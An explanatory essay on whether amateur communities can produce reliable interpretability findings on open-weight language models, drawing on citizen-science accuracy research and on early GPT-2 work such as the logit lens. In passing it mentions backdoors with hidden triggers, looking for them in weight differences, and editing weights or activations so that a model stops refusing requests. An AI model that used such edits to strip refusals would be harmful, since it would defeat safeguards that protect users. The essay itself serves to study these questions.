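# Can amateur communities working with open-weight models do reliable safety-relevant interpretability?

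## What amateurs can study once a model's weights are public

Anyone can download, run, inspect and change the weights, or trained numerical parameters, of an open-weight language model. Meta's Llama and most of Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight. The models behind Claude are closed, and the public can use them only through a website or a programming interface. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. Universities and AI companies publish most of the research, but open weights let hobbyists attempt the same work at home, and many do. Some of their findings would matter for safety if they held up, such as evidence that a model has a hidden behaviour or that a small change makes it easier to misuse. The reliability of such reports is an open question.

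### Weights, tokens, layers and activations

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It splits "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one per word, and turns each into a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes new lists to the next. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and "Paris" should have the highest.

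Training sets a model's weights, which hold what the model has learned and stay the same whatever text it processes. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and they change with every prompt. The eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has 32 layers and carries 4,096 numbers per token from each layer to the next, so the five-word sentence produces 5 × 32 × 4,096 = 655,360 of these numbers, with no labels to show what they represent. Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern in activations that seems to stand for one concept, such as France or capital cities. They often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

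Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that calling a model a "black box" conflates two complaints, that nobody can look inside it and that nobody has finished understanding what is there. Anyone who has the weights can examine the model layer by layer, which a chat user cannot do, but being able to look inside does not guarantee understanding. Henry compares the problem to studying the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.

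### What a chat window does not allow

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can record its activations. For example, they can run a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones through the model, save the activations at layer 15, and look for a pattern that separates the two sets.

Amateurs can also compare two versions of a model. Developers usually train a base model on a large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions or decline harmful requests, and many publish both versions. Subtracting the base model's weights from the later version's shows where the further training changed the weights and by how much, but not what effect the changes have. This weight difference is an obvious place to look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

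Anyone with a copy of the model can also edit it by setting some weights to zero, adding a chosen pattern to the activations at one layer, or deleting or repeating whole layers. These edits let people test guesses about how the model works internally, but also let them stop it from refusing requests.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) measured how much published research depends on access to model weights. The team, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight open model families and found 258 that needed the weights. Researchers fine-tuned a model, training it further for a particular task or subject, in 67% of those 258 papers and examined its internals in 27%. In a smaller set of 137 papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing but send prompts. OpenAI's fine-tuning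 service, the study's point of comparison, accepted a file of up to 512 megabytes and returned a few summary figures on training progress, but didn't show what had changed inside the model.

The CSET sample is good evidence of what open weights make possible, but it doesn't show how many amateurs use them, because it contains only published work and nearly 90% of the papers had academic authors. None of the eight model families came with its training data, so a person who finds an odd behaviour in one of them usually cannot trace it to the documents behind it.

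Open weights also make findings easier to trust, because a downloaded model stays unchanged and people can keep repeating experiments on it. Miller and colleagues note that nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model after the company retires it.

### Who the amateurs are

An amateur here is someone who does interpretability work unpaid and outside any AI laboratory or research group. Amateurs include hobbyists, students working on their own, and professionals from other fields, such as database engineers or physicists. The term does not imply a lack of skill. An engineer with twenty years' experience may write better code than most doctoral students but never have had a peer reviewer ask for a control condition.

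Like amateurs, independent researchers on grants may work from a spare room, but a funder pays for their time, and somebody has usually read their proposal first. Fellowships often add a mentor. Kola Ayonrinde, for instance, led a project in a fellows programme at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, to improve a tool for reading a model's middle layers, and reported it in *Circuits Updates* with Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026). An amateur has none of this support unless a stranger on a forum offers it. Some people fall between the two groups, such as Henry, who has written preprints and given a talk at a university event but, according to the essay, is not a full-time researcher.

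Nobody seems to have counted the amateurs who study open-weight models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, held almost two million of them when Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, but 1% of the models accounted for 99% of downloads, and most uploads probably have nothing to do with interpretability. *A Cartography* also summarises earlier research that describes the site's users as "nomadic" because they gather around a model on its release and soon move to the next. This makes findings harder to check, since the people best placed to repeat an experiment on an older model may have deleted it.

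### What lowered the cost

A model has to fit into the memory of a graphics processor, the chip that does the arithmetic. At two bytes per weight, seven billion weights take 14 gigabytes. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, ran interpretability experiments on models of three to seven billion weights using a 16-gigabyte consumer graphics card that costs about $500. Seventy billion weights take 140 gigabytes, more than any home card holds, though compression reduces this and cloud companies rent larger machines by the hour.

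Shared hardware is available for studying the biggest open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues) describes free software for writing an experiment on a model's internals in a few lines, and servers that run it remotely on models as large as the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. *eDIF* (Guggenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a European counterpart. Both services give researchers free access to the internals of widely used open models, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), which also lists computing power and expertise among the remaining barriers. The services are intended mainly for academic users.

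The laboratories have also released tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code along with a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring how models work internally. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published trained networks that turn the activations of popular open models into English sentences. These networks are easy to use, but it is also easy to trust their descriptions too much, because training rewards descriptions that let a second network rebuild the original activations and does not directly reward truth.

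Amateurs can also use AI coding assistants, which Jacopin describes as standard practice in software development. Someone who has never programmed a neural network can ask an assistant for a script that records activations and plots them. But easy analysis makes it harder to tell whether a plot means anything, because a person who can try two hundred comparisons in an evening will find several that look striking by chance.

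The models that matter most are still understudied. According to a comparison by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, most interpretability research is done on models well behind the best open ones, which in turn trail the best closed ones.

### Three claims that need different proof

Someone who announces a discovery about how a model refuses harmful requests may be claiming that a behaviour occurs, that some internal pattern accompanies it, and that the pattern causes it.

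Showing that a behaviour occurs requires only a model's outputs, so amateurs can do it through a chat window if they collect enough of them. Jacopin sent the same programming request 50 times to Mistral Medium, a closed model, with its randomness setting at zero and got 50 different files. A single screenshot of a model refusing, or failing to refuse, is therefore weak evidence even that the behaviour occurs.

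To show that a pattern accompanies refusal, one records activations on many prompts and checks whether the probability of refusal given the pattern differs from the overall probability, or p(refusal | pattern) ≠ p(refusal). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls this an association, after the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association justifies saying that one can read refusal off this layer, but not that the layer produces refusal. For example, an earlier layer might respond to violent vocabulary and feed both the pattern and the refusal. The pattern would then predict refusals quite well without helping to cause them.

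A causal claim needs an intervention. The experimenter sets the pattern to a chosen value and compares the resulting refusal rate, p(refusal | do(pattern := value)), with the ordinary one. The "do" means that the experimenter set the pattern rather than waiting for it to occur. If adding the pattern makes the model refuse harmless questions, and deleting it makes the model answer harmful ones, the pattern influences refusal under the conditions tested. According to Joshi and colleagues, this doesn't establish that the pattern is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it works the same way on new kinds of prompts. They consider claims about single cases, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered, largely unverifiable without specially controlled data.

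A null result is also hard to interpret. Networks often contain several routes to the same output, so deleting one may have no visible effect if another compensates.

Jacopin's study makes all three claims. The behaviour is that AI models preserve software tests more reliably when the tests are inside the code than when they are in a separate block. The accompanying pattern is in attention, which measures how strongly a model draws on earlier tokens while processing a later one. In five of seven open models, markers of the inline tests had links 2.8 to 4.4 times as strong. To test the cause, Jacopin disabled those links in five models and measured the effect. This is more than many amateur posts offer. But most of the behavioural evidence comes from Claude models, whose weights are closed, and the internal evidence comes from small open models, so the explanation of Claude's behaviour is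 inferred from other models.

The most common mistake is to infer causation from correlation. Joshi and colleagues find it in some of the best-known professional papers, so it is not limited to amateurs.

### What "reliable" means

A finding counts as reliable if it can be reproduced, passes negative controls, matches the known answer where there is one, and is stated no more strongly than the data support.

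Repeating a result means having other people test it, using other prompts and random starting points, and trying other models if the claim is general. Repetition is necessary, but it doesn't prove that a result is correct, because a faulty analysis can produce the same error each time.

A negative control tests for a claimed effect in a case where it should be absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard analysis of the day, they found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with its weights randomised so that it had learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's internal patterns still correlated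 with whether the review was favourable, and a simple classifier reading its activations reached "nontrivial" accuracy.

At the usual 5% significance threshold, a thousand comparisons with no real effect give about fifty false discoveries, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons removes most of them. A misleading result is harder to catch when the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the same method finds in a randomised network. Sparse autoencoders are among the methods at risk, since they also yield plausible features from random networks. An amateur can check for this at home, at least with a small model, by scrambling the weights and rerunning the whole analysis.

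Known answers for checking interpretability findings are scarce, because nobody has a complete record of what a model learned in training. They exist where someone deliberately planted a behaviour and recorded it. Citizen-science projects can check volunteers' work more easily, by mixing in items that experts have already classified (gold-standard items) and scoring the volunteers on those.

Careful wording requires no extra resources, but it is the test people fail most easily. "This feature is active on text about deception" and "this is the model's deception feature" may rest on the same data. If a description predicts when a feature will be active on new text, Joshi and colleagues would allow the first claim but not the second. They add that automatically generated descriptions can score well even on random structure.

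### How settled the professional field is

Not all professional work meets this standard either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a book-length survey of interpretability for safety, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. It says the field's standards are still evolving and cites recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

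Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks completely by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained why the team had turned to work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Tools that translate activations into text were doing better, and Anthropic already based some of its monitoring on them, but they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

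Researchers still disagree about how networks represent concepts. Much of the field accepts superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts, and sparse autoencoders exist largely to separate those concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence and that most neurons make sense as they are. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and once accepted the standard view, offers this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, many amateurs have followed professional advice to use a tool they did not need.

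By itself, neither disagreement with a laboratory nor use of its tools shows whether an amateur's result is reliable. But laboratories can study closed models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and check their readings against independent methods. Lindsey's case for urgency rests on similar closed models, which increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning and whose internals amateurs cannot examine.

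## How accurate volunteer data are in citizen science

Ecologists and astronomers have worked with unpaid volunteers for far longer than AI researchers have, and have often measured the volunteers' accuracy. In citizen science, members of the public collect or classify data for research. The National Audubon Society's Christmas Bird Count began in 1900, and volunteers now also test river water, sort telescope images and identify animals in photographs. Ecologists can often check volunteers' data by sending a professional to the same pond or forest plot and comparing the results.

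Identifying a zebra is much easier than showing that a pattern in a model's activations causes refusals, so accuracy rates from ecology don't carry over to interpretability. Ecologists' methods for catching and correcting volunteers' errors are more likely to apply.

### Volunteers compared with professionals

Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017), in *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*, collected 63 studies in ecology and environmental science, all published before 2014, that compared volunteers' data with reference data, usually from professionals. The studies contained 1,363 comparisons, on tasks from counting a species to measuring nitrogen in water. The team set a minimum standard for each of the main ways of comparing two sets of data:

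| Type of comparison | Number of comparisons | Minimum standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test for a difference | 528 | No significant difference at the 5% level | 62% |
| Percent agreement | 525 | At least 80% | 55% |
| Correlation | 81 | At least 0.5 | 51% |

Volunteers fell short in 38% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the method. Yet 73% of the studies' abstracts used positive words for the data, such as "accurate", "reliable" or "valuable", and only 13% were negative. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues suggest two reasons why the abstracts were more positive than the results. Researchers who test volunteers on many tasks can report that the volunteers did well enough on some of them. Researchers also have no agreed definition of "reliable", so one team may accept 70% agreement while another rejects it. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues recommend deciding what is good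 enough before collecting data, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result.

A more recent review, *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025), lists 46 studies with positive findings on the quality of volunteer data, 24 with neutral or mixed findings and 8 with negative ones. The review counts studies by their overall verdict, and the abstracts in the 2017 review show that these verdicts can be generous.

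### Why the standards are low

Aceves-Bueno and colleagues describe their own standards as relatively low. A test that finds no significant difference may simply have had too little data to detect one. Suppose volunteers and professionals each survey five ponds, and the volunteers miss a third of the frogs. Frog numbers vary so much between ponds that the test may well not detect the error, and the comparison would then count in the volunteers' favour. The share of tests that did find a significant difference is more informative. If the two groups' data had been equivalent, about 5% of the tests would have found one by chance, but 38% did. When the team combined the results of all the tests using Fisher's method, volunteers and professionals differed significantly overall.

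A correlation of 0.5 means the professionals' figures account for only a quarter of the variation in the volunteers' figures (0.5² = 0.25). Correlation also doesn't detect consistent errors. If a volunteer always reports twice as many birds as the professional, the two sets of counts have a perfect correlation of 1.

Percent agreement takes no account of luck. Imagine two people surveying for a rare plant who don't look at the ground at all and write "absent" at random for 90% of the sites. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of sites and pass the 80% standard. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues recommend also reporting Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance:

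κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the two people who never looked, this is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. The same problem affects searches for rare behaviour in AI models. If one prompt in a hundred triggers a backdoor, a detector that never flags anything is right on 99% of the prompts.

### What went with accuracy

The 2017 review also used a regression to estimate which project features were associated with higher percent agreement. Training added about 22 percentage points and specialised knowledge 10. Taking part for seven months to a year added 19 points, although this narrowly missed statistical significance. Volunteers with an economic or health interest in the outcome scored 68 points higher than other volunteers, the largest effect for any volunteer characteristic. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues suggest, for instance,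 that a study of mussels might recruit people who harvest them.

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The regression explained only about 20% of the variation, and its coefficients imply 142% agreement for a trained group with a personal stake, surveying on land. Projects that train their volunteers may also be better run in other ways. Surprisingly, volunteers who monitored a site repeatedly did 13 points worse than those who monitored it once. According to the abstract, larger groups were more accurate, but the differences between group sizes were not significant.

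A personal stake may not help in amateur interpretability. A mussel harvester wants an accurate count of the mussels, but someone who hopes to post a striking discovery about an AI model wants a particular answer.

### Professionals make mistakes too

Most of these comparisons treat the professional's answer as correct. In an earlier systematic review of volunteer surveys, professionals were more accurate in only four of the seven cases where researchers had judged both groups by the same standard. Seven cases are too few to show that the two groups are equally accurate, but they give reason to doubt that the volunteer is wrong in every disagreement.

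Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing data quality in citizen science*, give error rates for professionals. In one study, professionals recording target plants were right 88% of the time. Experienced observers flying over Alaska in ideal conditions saw only 68% of the moose known to be there. Kosmala and colleagues argue that people should judge each dataset by how the project worked, not by whether the workers were paid.

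Kosmala and colleagues are much more optimistic than the 2017 review, and conclude that volunteers can match or beat professionals. I don't think their conclusion conflicts with the review's.

The 2017 review measured how well volunteers did across all published comparisons, while the 2016 article is mostly about projects that had found ways to control errors. Kosmala had helped run one of the best known of these projects, Snapshot Serengeti.

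### Snapshot Serengeti

From 2010, ecologists ran 225 heat- and motion-triggered cameras across 1,125 square kilometres of Serengeti National Park in Tanzania. By May 2013 the cameras had produced 1.2 million image sets, each of one to three photographs taken within about a second. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) describes how the public sorted them. More than 28,000 registered volunteers and about 40,000 unregistered ones made 10.8 million classifications on a website. They cleared an 18-month backlog within three days of the website's launch.

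The volunteers had no training and took no test. They chose from a list of 48 species and groups, which they could filter by features such as colour and horn shape, and then counted the animals. The site had a "nothing here" button but no "I don't know" button, because people who tried an early version had used it too often.

About 27 people viewed each image that contained an animal. A simple program then chose the species with the most votes (the plurality), even without a majority. If seven of 15 people chose wildebeest, five buffalo and three topi (a kind of antelope), the program would choose wildebeest. For the number of animals, the program took the median of the volunteers' counts.

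To measure accuracy, five researchers with long experience of identifying wildlife classified 4,149 randomly chosen image sets. The volunteers' vote on species matched the expert answer in 96.6% of them. The paper's summary gives 90% accuracy for counts, but that figure depends on how much error is allowed. The count categories were each number from 1 to 10, then 11–50, and 51 or more. The volunteers' count matched the experts' exactly in 76.4% of cases and was within one category in 93%. Exact matches fell from 97.5% for a single animal to 18.5% for groups of ten.

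Experts also found counting hard. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) report in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* that when more than one expert counted the animals in an image, they agreed only 74% of the time. This later analysis left out images in which volunteers had reported several species, and the vote matched the expert answer on 97.9% of the rest. Single experts scored 96.6% against the panel's final answers, so the vote was slightly more accurate than one expert. A person going through thousands of photographs gets tired and makes mistakes, but 27 people are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same image.

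The checking procedure may have made the volunteers' vote look slightly more accurate than it was. Two of the researchers made the final decision on an image if an expert disagreed with the volunteers or had marked it as difficult. If the expert and the volunteers agreed on a wrong answer, it would have counted as correct unless the expert had marked the image as difficult.

The averages also depend heavily on common animals. Wildebeest and zebra made up about 60% of the sightings in the 2015 expert sample, and the vote was right on more than 99% of them. It was right on about 95% of all other sightings, but on only 82% of Grant's gazelle sightings and 75% of sightings of birds without their own category. In the larger sample that Swanson and colleagues used in 2016 to study individual species, accuracy was 70% for jackals and 50% for aardwolves, small insect-eating relatives of the hyena.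 An ecologist who studies aardwolves can't rely on the 97.9% figure. Safety researchers have a similar problem because the behaviours they most want to find are often rare.

### How disagreement shows which answers to check

Experts could not review 1.2 million image sets, so the team needed a way to find the answers most likely to be wrong. The 2016 analysis tested three measures calculated from the votes.

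Fraction support is the share of people who voted for the winning species. Fraction blank is the share who clicked "nothing here" on an image that the vote says contains an animal. Evenness measures how widely the votes for animals are spread:

evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S

Here S is the number of different species that people named and pᵢ is the share of votes for species i. Evenness is 0 if everybody names the same species and 1 if the votes divide equally. The 2015 paper includes individual votes for three images, and the measures for these work out as follows:

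| Correct answer | Votes | Evenness | Fraction support | Fraction blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 10 giraffe | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Spotted hyena | 10 spotted hyena, 2 warthog, 1 jackal, 1 wildcat | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Impala | 5 impala, 5 Grant's gazelle, 5 dik-dik, 3 reedbuck, 3 Thomson's gazelle, 1 waterbuck, 3 "nothing here" | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The program's answer was right for all three, but the impala was lucky, since in these votes it only tied with two other antelopes.

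Evenness was the best single predictor of whether an answer was correct. The vote was right 99.8% of the time when evenness was below 0.5, 85% when it was above 0.5, and 71% when it was above 0.75. Fraction blank was the best predictor of whether anyone could identify the animal, because some volunteers clicked "nothing here" when they saw only a blur or part of a leg.

A project can therefore send every image with an evenness above 0.5 to an expert and accept the rest. The expert would then review the hyena image unnecessarily. A threshold of 0.75 would avoid that work but let more errors through. Swanson and colleagues advise people who study a rare species to also check uncertain images of similar-looking animals, because volunteers may have mistaken the rare species for a common one.

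Amateurs who study AI models could use disagreement in the same way, but only if several people answered the same question, because a single forum post isn't enough to calculate an evenness score.

### The arithmetic of voting

Voting improves accuracy when people make different mistakes. Suppose five people each have a 70% chance of being right, and they choose independently between two answers. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

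10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that adding voters makes a majority vote more accurate if each voter is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. If each person is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time with five people and 98% with 25. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures are 32% and 15%.

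When volunteers choose from a long list of species, the most popular answer can be right even if most of them are wrong. If 40% of people tend to choose the right species and the other 60% split their votes among six wrong ones, the right species will usually come first, but it will usually lose if the 60% all choose the same lookalike.

These calculations assume that volunteers make errors independently, but people looking at the same blurred photograph can make the same mistake. Suppose everyone misidentifies the same tenth of the photographs, and each person independently gets 78% of the others right. Individual accuracy is still about 70%, and five votes still give a correct majority about 83% of the time. But adding more votes can't raise that above 90%, because everyone still gets the same tenth wrong.

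Snapshot Serengeti's volunteers were individually right about 85% of the time when identifying animals, but their errors were not independent. Five independent people with that accuracy would produce a correct majority 97% of the time, and ten would do so more than 99% of the time. When Swanson and colleagues drew random samples from the real votes, accuracy was about 90% with five votes, 95% with ten and close to 98% with more than 20. Ten real votes were therefore less accurate than five independent ones would have been. For the rarest animals, such as civets, genets and striped hyenas, accuracy remained low even after 30 votes.

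Amateurs who learned interpretability from one tutorial, or who rely on the same AI coding assistant, may also share its errors without knowing it.

### Committed volunteers, museum visitors and AI

The quality of the voters matters as well as their number. *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data* (Sharpe, Hill and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups on the same 4,849 sequences of British wildlife photographs. One group had registered with MammalWeb, a project that asks volunteers to identify mammals. The other group were anonymous visitors who used touchscreens at a museum in Newcastle and may have had little idea what the task was for.

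Individual answers from registered users were right 94% of the time, and their combined votes were right 97% of the time. The figures for museum visitors were 55% and 71%. Visitors cast slightly more votes per sequence, about eight compared with seven, so a shortage of votes doesn't explain their lower accuracy. An answer had a 95% chance of being right once six registered users or twelve visitors agreed on it.

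One specialised AI image classifier scored 78%. Its developers had reported much better results, but it had not been trained on photographs from these sites, and this kind of model often does worse in new places. Its score therefore doesn't show how accurate AI is in general.

Combining people's answers with the classifier's gave the most useful result. When the visitors' vote and the classifier agreed, their answer was right 98% of the time, even though neither was very accurate alone. People and software tend to make different mistakes, so they are less likely to agree on a wrong answer. But they agreed on only 1,713 sequences, about 35% of the total, and these were probably the easier ones, so someone still had to classify the rest. When the first registered user and the classifier agreed, which happened for 76% of the sequences, their answer was right 96% of the time.

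This suggests that checking an amateur finding about an AI model with a different method is more useful than having another person repeat the original method. It also suggests that amateurs vary too much to have a single accuracy rate. A database engineer who spends six months on one model is more like MammalWeb's registered users than like a passer-by using a touchscreen.

### How projects verify records

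Many projects cannot use voting because each sighting has only one observer. *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data* (Baker, Drury and colleagues, 2021) looked for the checking methods of 259 projects that had contributed to published research. It found that 118 used experts, 24 used agreement among the community and 14 used automatic checks, with some projects using more than one method. It found no information for the other 117. Some of those projects may check their data without describing how, but users of the data cannot tell whether they do.

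Expert review is the most common check in other surveys too. *The role of citizen science in mosquito-borne disease surveillance and control* (2026) reviews 61 studies, of which 33 relied on experts to check volunteers' reports and only three on fully automatic classification. Caren Cooper, a scientist who works with volunteers, summarises a survey of mostly North American projects in SciStarter's *Quality and quantity with citizen science*. More than three-quarters of the projects used expert review, 40% asked for photographs, almost a quarter had several people do the same task, and just over a fifth trained volunteers as part of quality control.

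Expert review is accurate but slow, and it requires enough experts. Community agreement spreads the work among many people, but they need a photograph or recording to judge. On iSpot, a website for identifying wildlife, users earn a separate reputation for each group of species as others confirm their identifications, so a good botanist doesn't automatically count as an authority on beetles. Baker and colleagues found that every project in their review that used automatic checks combined them with another method. They recommend letting software or the community handle most records and keeping experts for the doubtful ones.

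eBird, a database of more than two billion bird sightings run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, works roughly this way. Volunteers with local knowledge set the highest number of each species that anyone should expect to see in a region on a given date. In Lubbock County, Texas, for example, the filter flags any report of more than 10 Chihuahuan ravens, or of more than 50 horned larks in June. The birdwatcher then has to provide details, and a volunteer reviewer decides whether the record should enter the public database. In 2017 the filters flagged about 4.1 million records, 4.6% of that year's total, and reviewers rejected 43% of those.

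The filters test whether a sighting is plausible, so they miss plausible mistakes. Streby and colleagues demonstrated this in *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects* by creating 196 imaginary birdwatchers and submitting 19,491 invented sightings. eBird accepted all 19,296 that met the filters' criteria. The study was controversial, and after a dispute over ethics approval, the lead author's university barred the team from using a small part of the data.

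Streby and colleagues showed that a person who invents believable sightings can get them accepted by eBird. They didn't measure how often honest birdwatchers make believable mistakes, so their experiment doesn't support conclusions as strong as theirs, that eBird's checks mostly reproduce what its reviewers already believe and that no statistical method can repair the database. They also say that eBird accepts at most 29% of unexpected but true sightings. However, every sighting they submitted was false and should have been rejected, so the rejections don't show how eBird treats true ones.

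This weakness still matters for interpretability. Forum readers can accept a neat but wrong explanation of how a model works because it fits what they expect, and scrutinize a correct but surprising one more closely.

### Conditions for reliable volunteer work

Successful projects give volunteers a small task that many people can repeat. In the studies that Kosmala and colleagues reviewed, accuracy fell quickly as the task got harder. Volunteers identified "easy" plant species correctly 82% of the time and "hard" ones 65%. Volunteers named the genus of street trees correctly 94% of the time and the species 79%. Twelve- and thirteen-year-olds identified a crab's species correctly 95% of the time and its sex 80%.

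The answers also need to mean the same thing to everybody. In the late 1800s, American ornithologists asked lighthouse keepers to report migrating birds killed by flying into the lights. According to SciStarter, most keepers were not birdwatchers and sent back names such as "sea robins" and "bee martins", which the ornithologists couldn't match to species. Giving volunteers a list of 48 animals with pictures avoids this problem. Hobbyists who name the features they find inside a model have no such list, and two people may use "deception" for different patterns.

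Some interpretability work divides into small tasks, such as explaining single neurons, which volunteers do on Neuronpedia. In most amateur projects, however, one person chooses the question, writes the code, runs the experiment and interprets the result, and can make a mistake at each stage.

Several people also need to judge the same item without first seeing one another's answers. On Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify galaxies, each person labels an image independently and the project then combines the labels. Projects can improve on a simple vote by giving more weight to people who are usually right, which in one analysis of Snapshot Serengeti data raised accuracy from 96.4% to 98.6%. When an amateur finding is discussed online, however, readers tend to see the author's conclusion before they look at the evidence, so their approving comments are not independent judgments.

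Finally, a project needs some gold-standard items, which are items with known answers. Stardust@home, whose volunteers search microscope images for grains of interstellar dust, mixes in such images and tells volunteers how well they are doing. Planet Hunters, whose volunteers look for planets in measurements of stars' brightness, adds artificial signals for the same purpose.

Swanson and colleagues recommend that every project measure its own accuracy against expert answers, because accuracy depends on the species, the website and the volunteers. The items used for this check also have to resemble the cases that matter, since a volunteer who correctly identifies a common animal such as a zebra may still miss a rare one such as an aardwolf.

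## The logit lens and the "an" neuron: early findings from outside the laboratories

Researchers have no known answers against which to check a discovery inside a language model, so they learn how reliable it is only as other people test it. Two early findings about GPT-2, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, have been public long enough for that to happen. They are the logit lens, a method that a pseudonymous blogger posted in 2020, and the "an" neuron, a single neuron that two people found during a weekend contest.

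### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

A language model normally turns its activations into a prediction only after its last layer. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) described what happens if one does this after every layer, and named the method the logit lens. The post, *interpreting GPT*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers and carries 1,600 numbers per token between them. After the last layer, it multiplies these numbers by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score (a logit) for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens takes the activation after a middle layer, skips all the later layers, and applies the same final step:

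prediction at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. For example, a tiny model might have a rescaled activation of (2, 1) and a three-word vocabulary, with weights (1, 1) for "Paris", (1, −1) for "London" and (0, 1) for "the". The scores are then 3, 1 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 79% for "Paris" and 11% for each of the others.

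nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on the summary of the research paper that introduced GPT-3. After the words "model with 175", the top guess in some middle layers was "million". It later changed to a comma, and the correct word was "billion". The earliest layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the later ones refined the guess.

The logit lens works because each layer adds to the activation it receives instead of replacing it. The final activation is therefore h_ℓ plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero. The reading makes sense if these additions are small refinements. But nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its activations at every layer and still do the same computation, which would make the readings meaningless.

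The post linked to a notebook of code that anyone could run in a browser, so readers could check the pseudonymous author's results themselves. nostalgebraist had concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately, because the activations after the first layer already looked much more like the output. Two commenters soon improved the analysis by suggesting that each layer's distance from the input be measured as well. Measured that way, the jump at the first layer was far smaller, and nostalgebraist added a section calling the original picture misleading. Another reader later pointed out that a paper on BERT had described essentially the same technique a few months before the post.

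### Where the logit lens failed

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the logit lens on other models and found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo family. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested it much more widely, on models of up to 20 billion weights, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They found that it also failed on BLOOM and on the 125-million-weight version of OPT. In more than half the layers of these two models, the top "prediction" was often the token the model had been given. In the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-Neo, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.

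The lens could also mislead when its readings looked sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared them with the model's average final predictions. At most layers of the same GPT-Neo model, the gap between the two probability distributions was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. The lens consistently gave some words too much probability and others too little, so a word that seemed to gain support from layer to layer might only have been scored too low in the earlier layers.

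Their solution, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer:

prediction at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The matrix A_ℓ converts the activation from the format used at layer ℓ to the format the output step uses, and b_ℓ is a fixed list of numbers that approximates what the later layers add on average. Training adjusts both to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Because the target is that prediction and not the correct next word, training doesn't push the correction to learn things the model hasn't learned.

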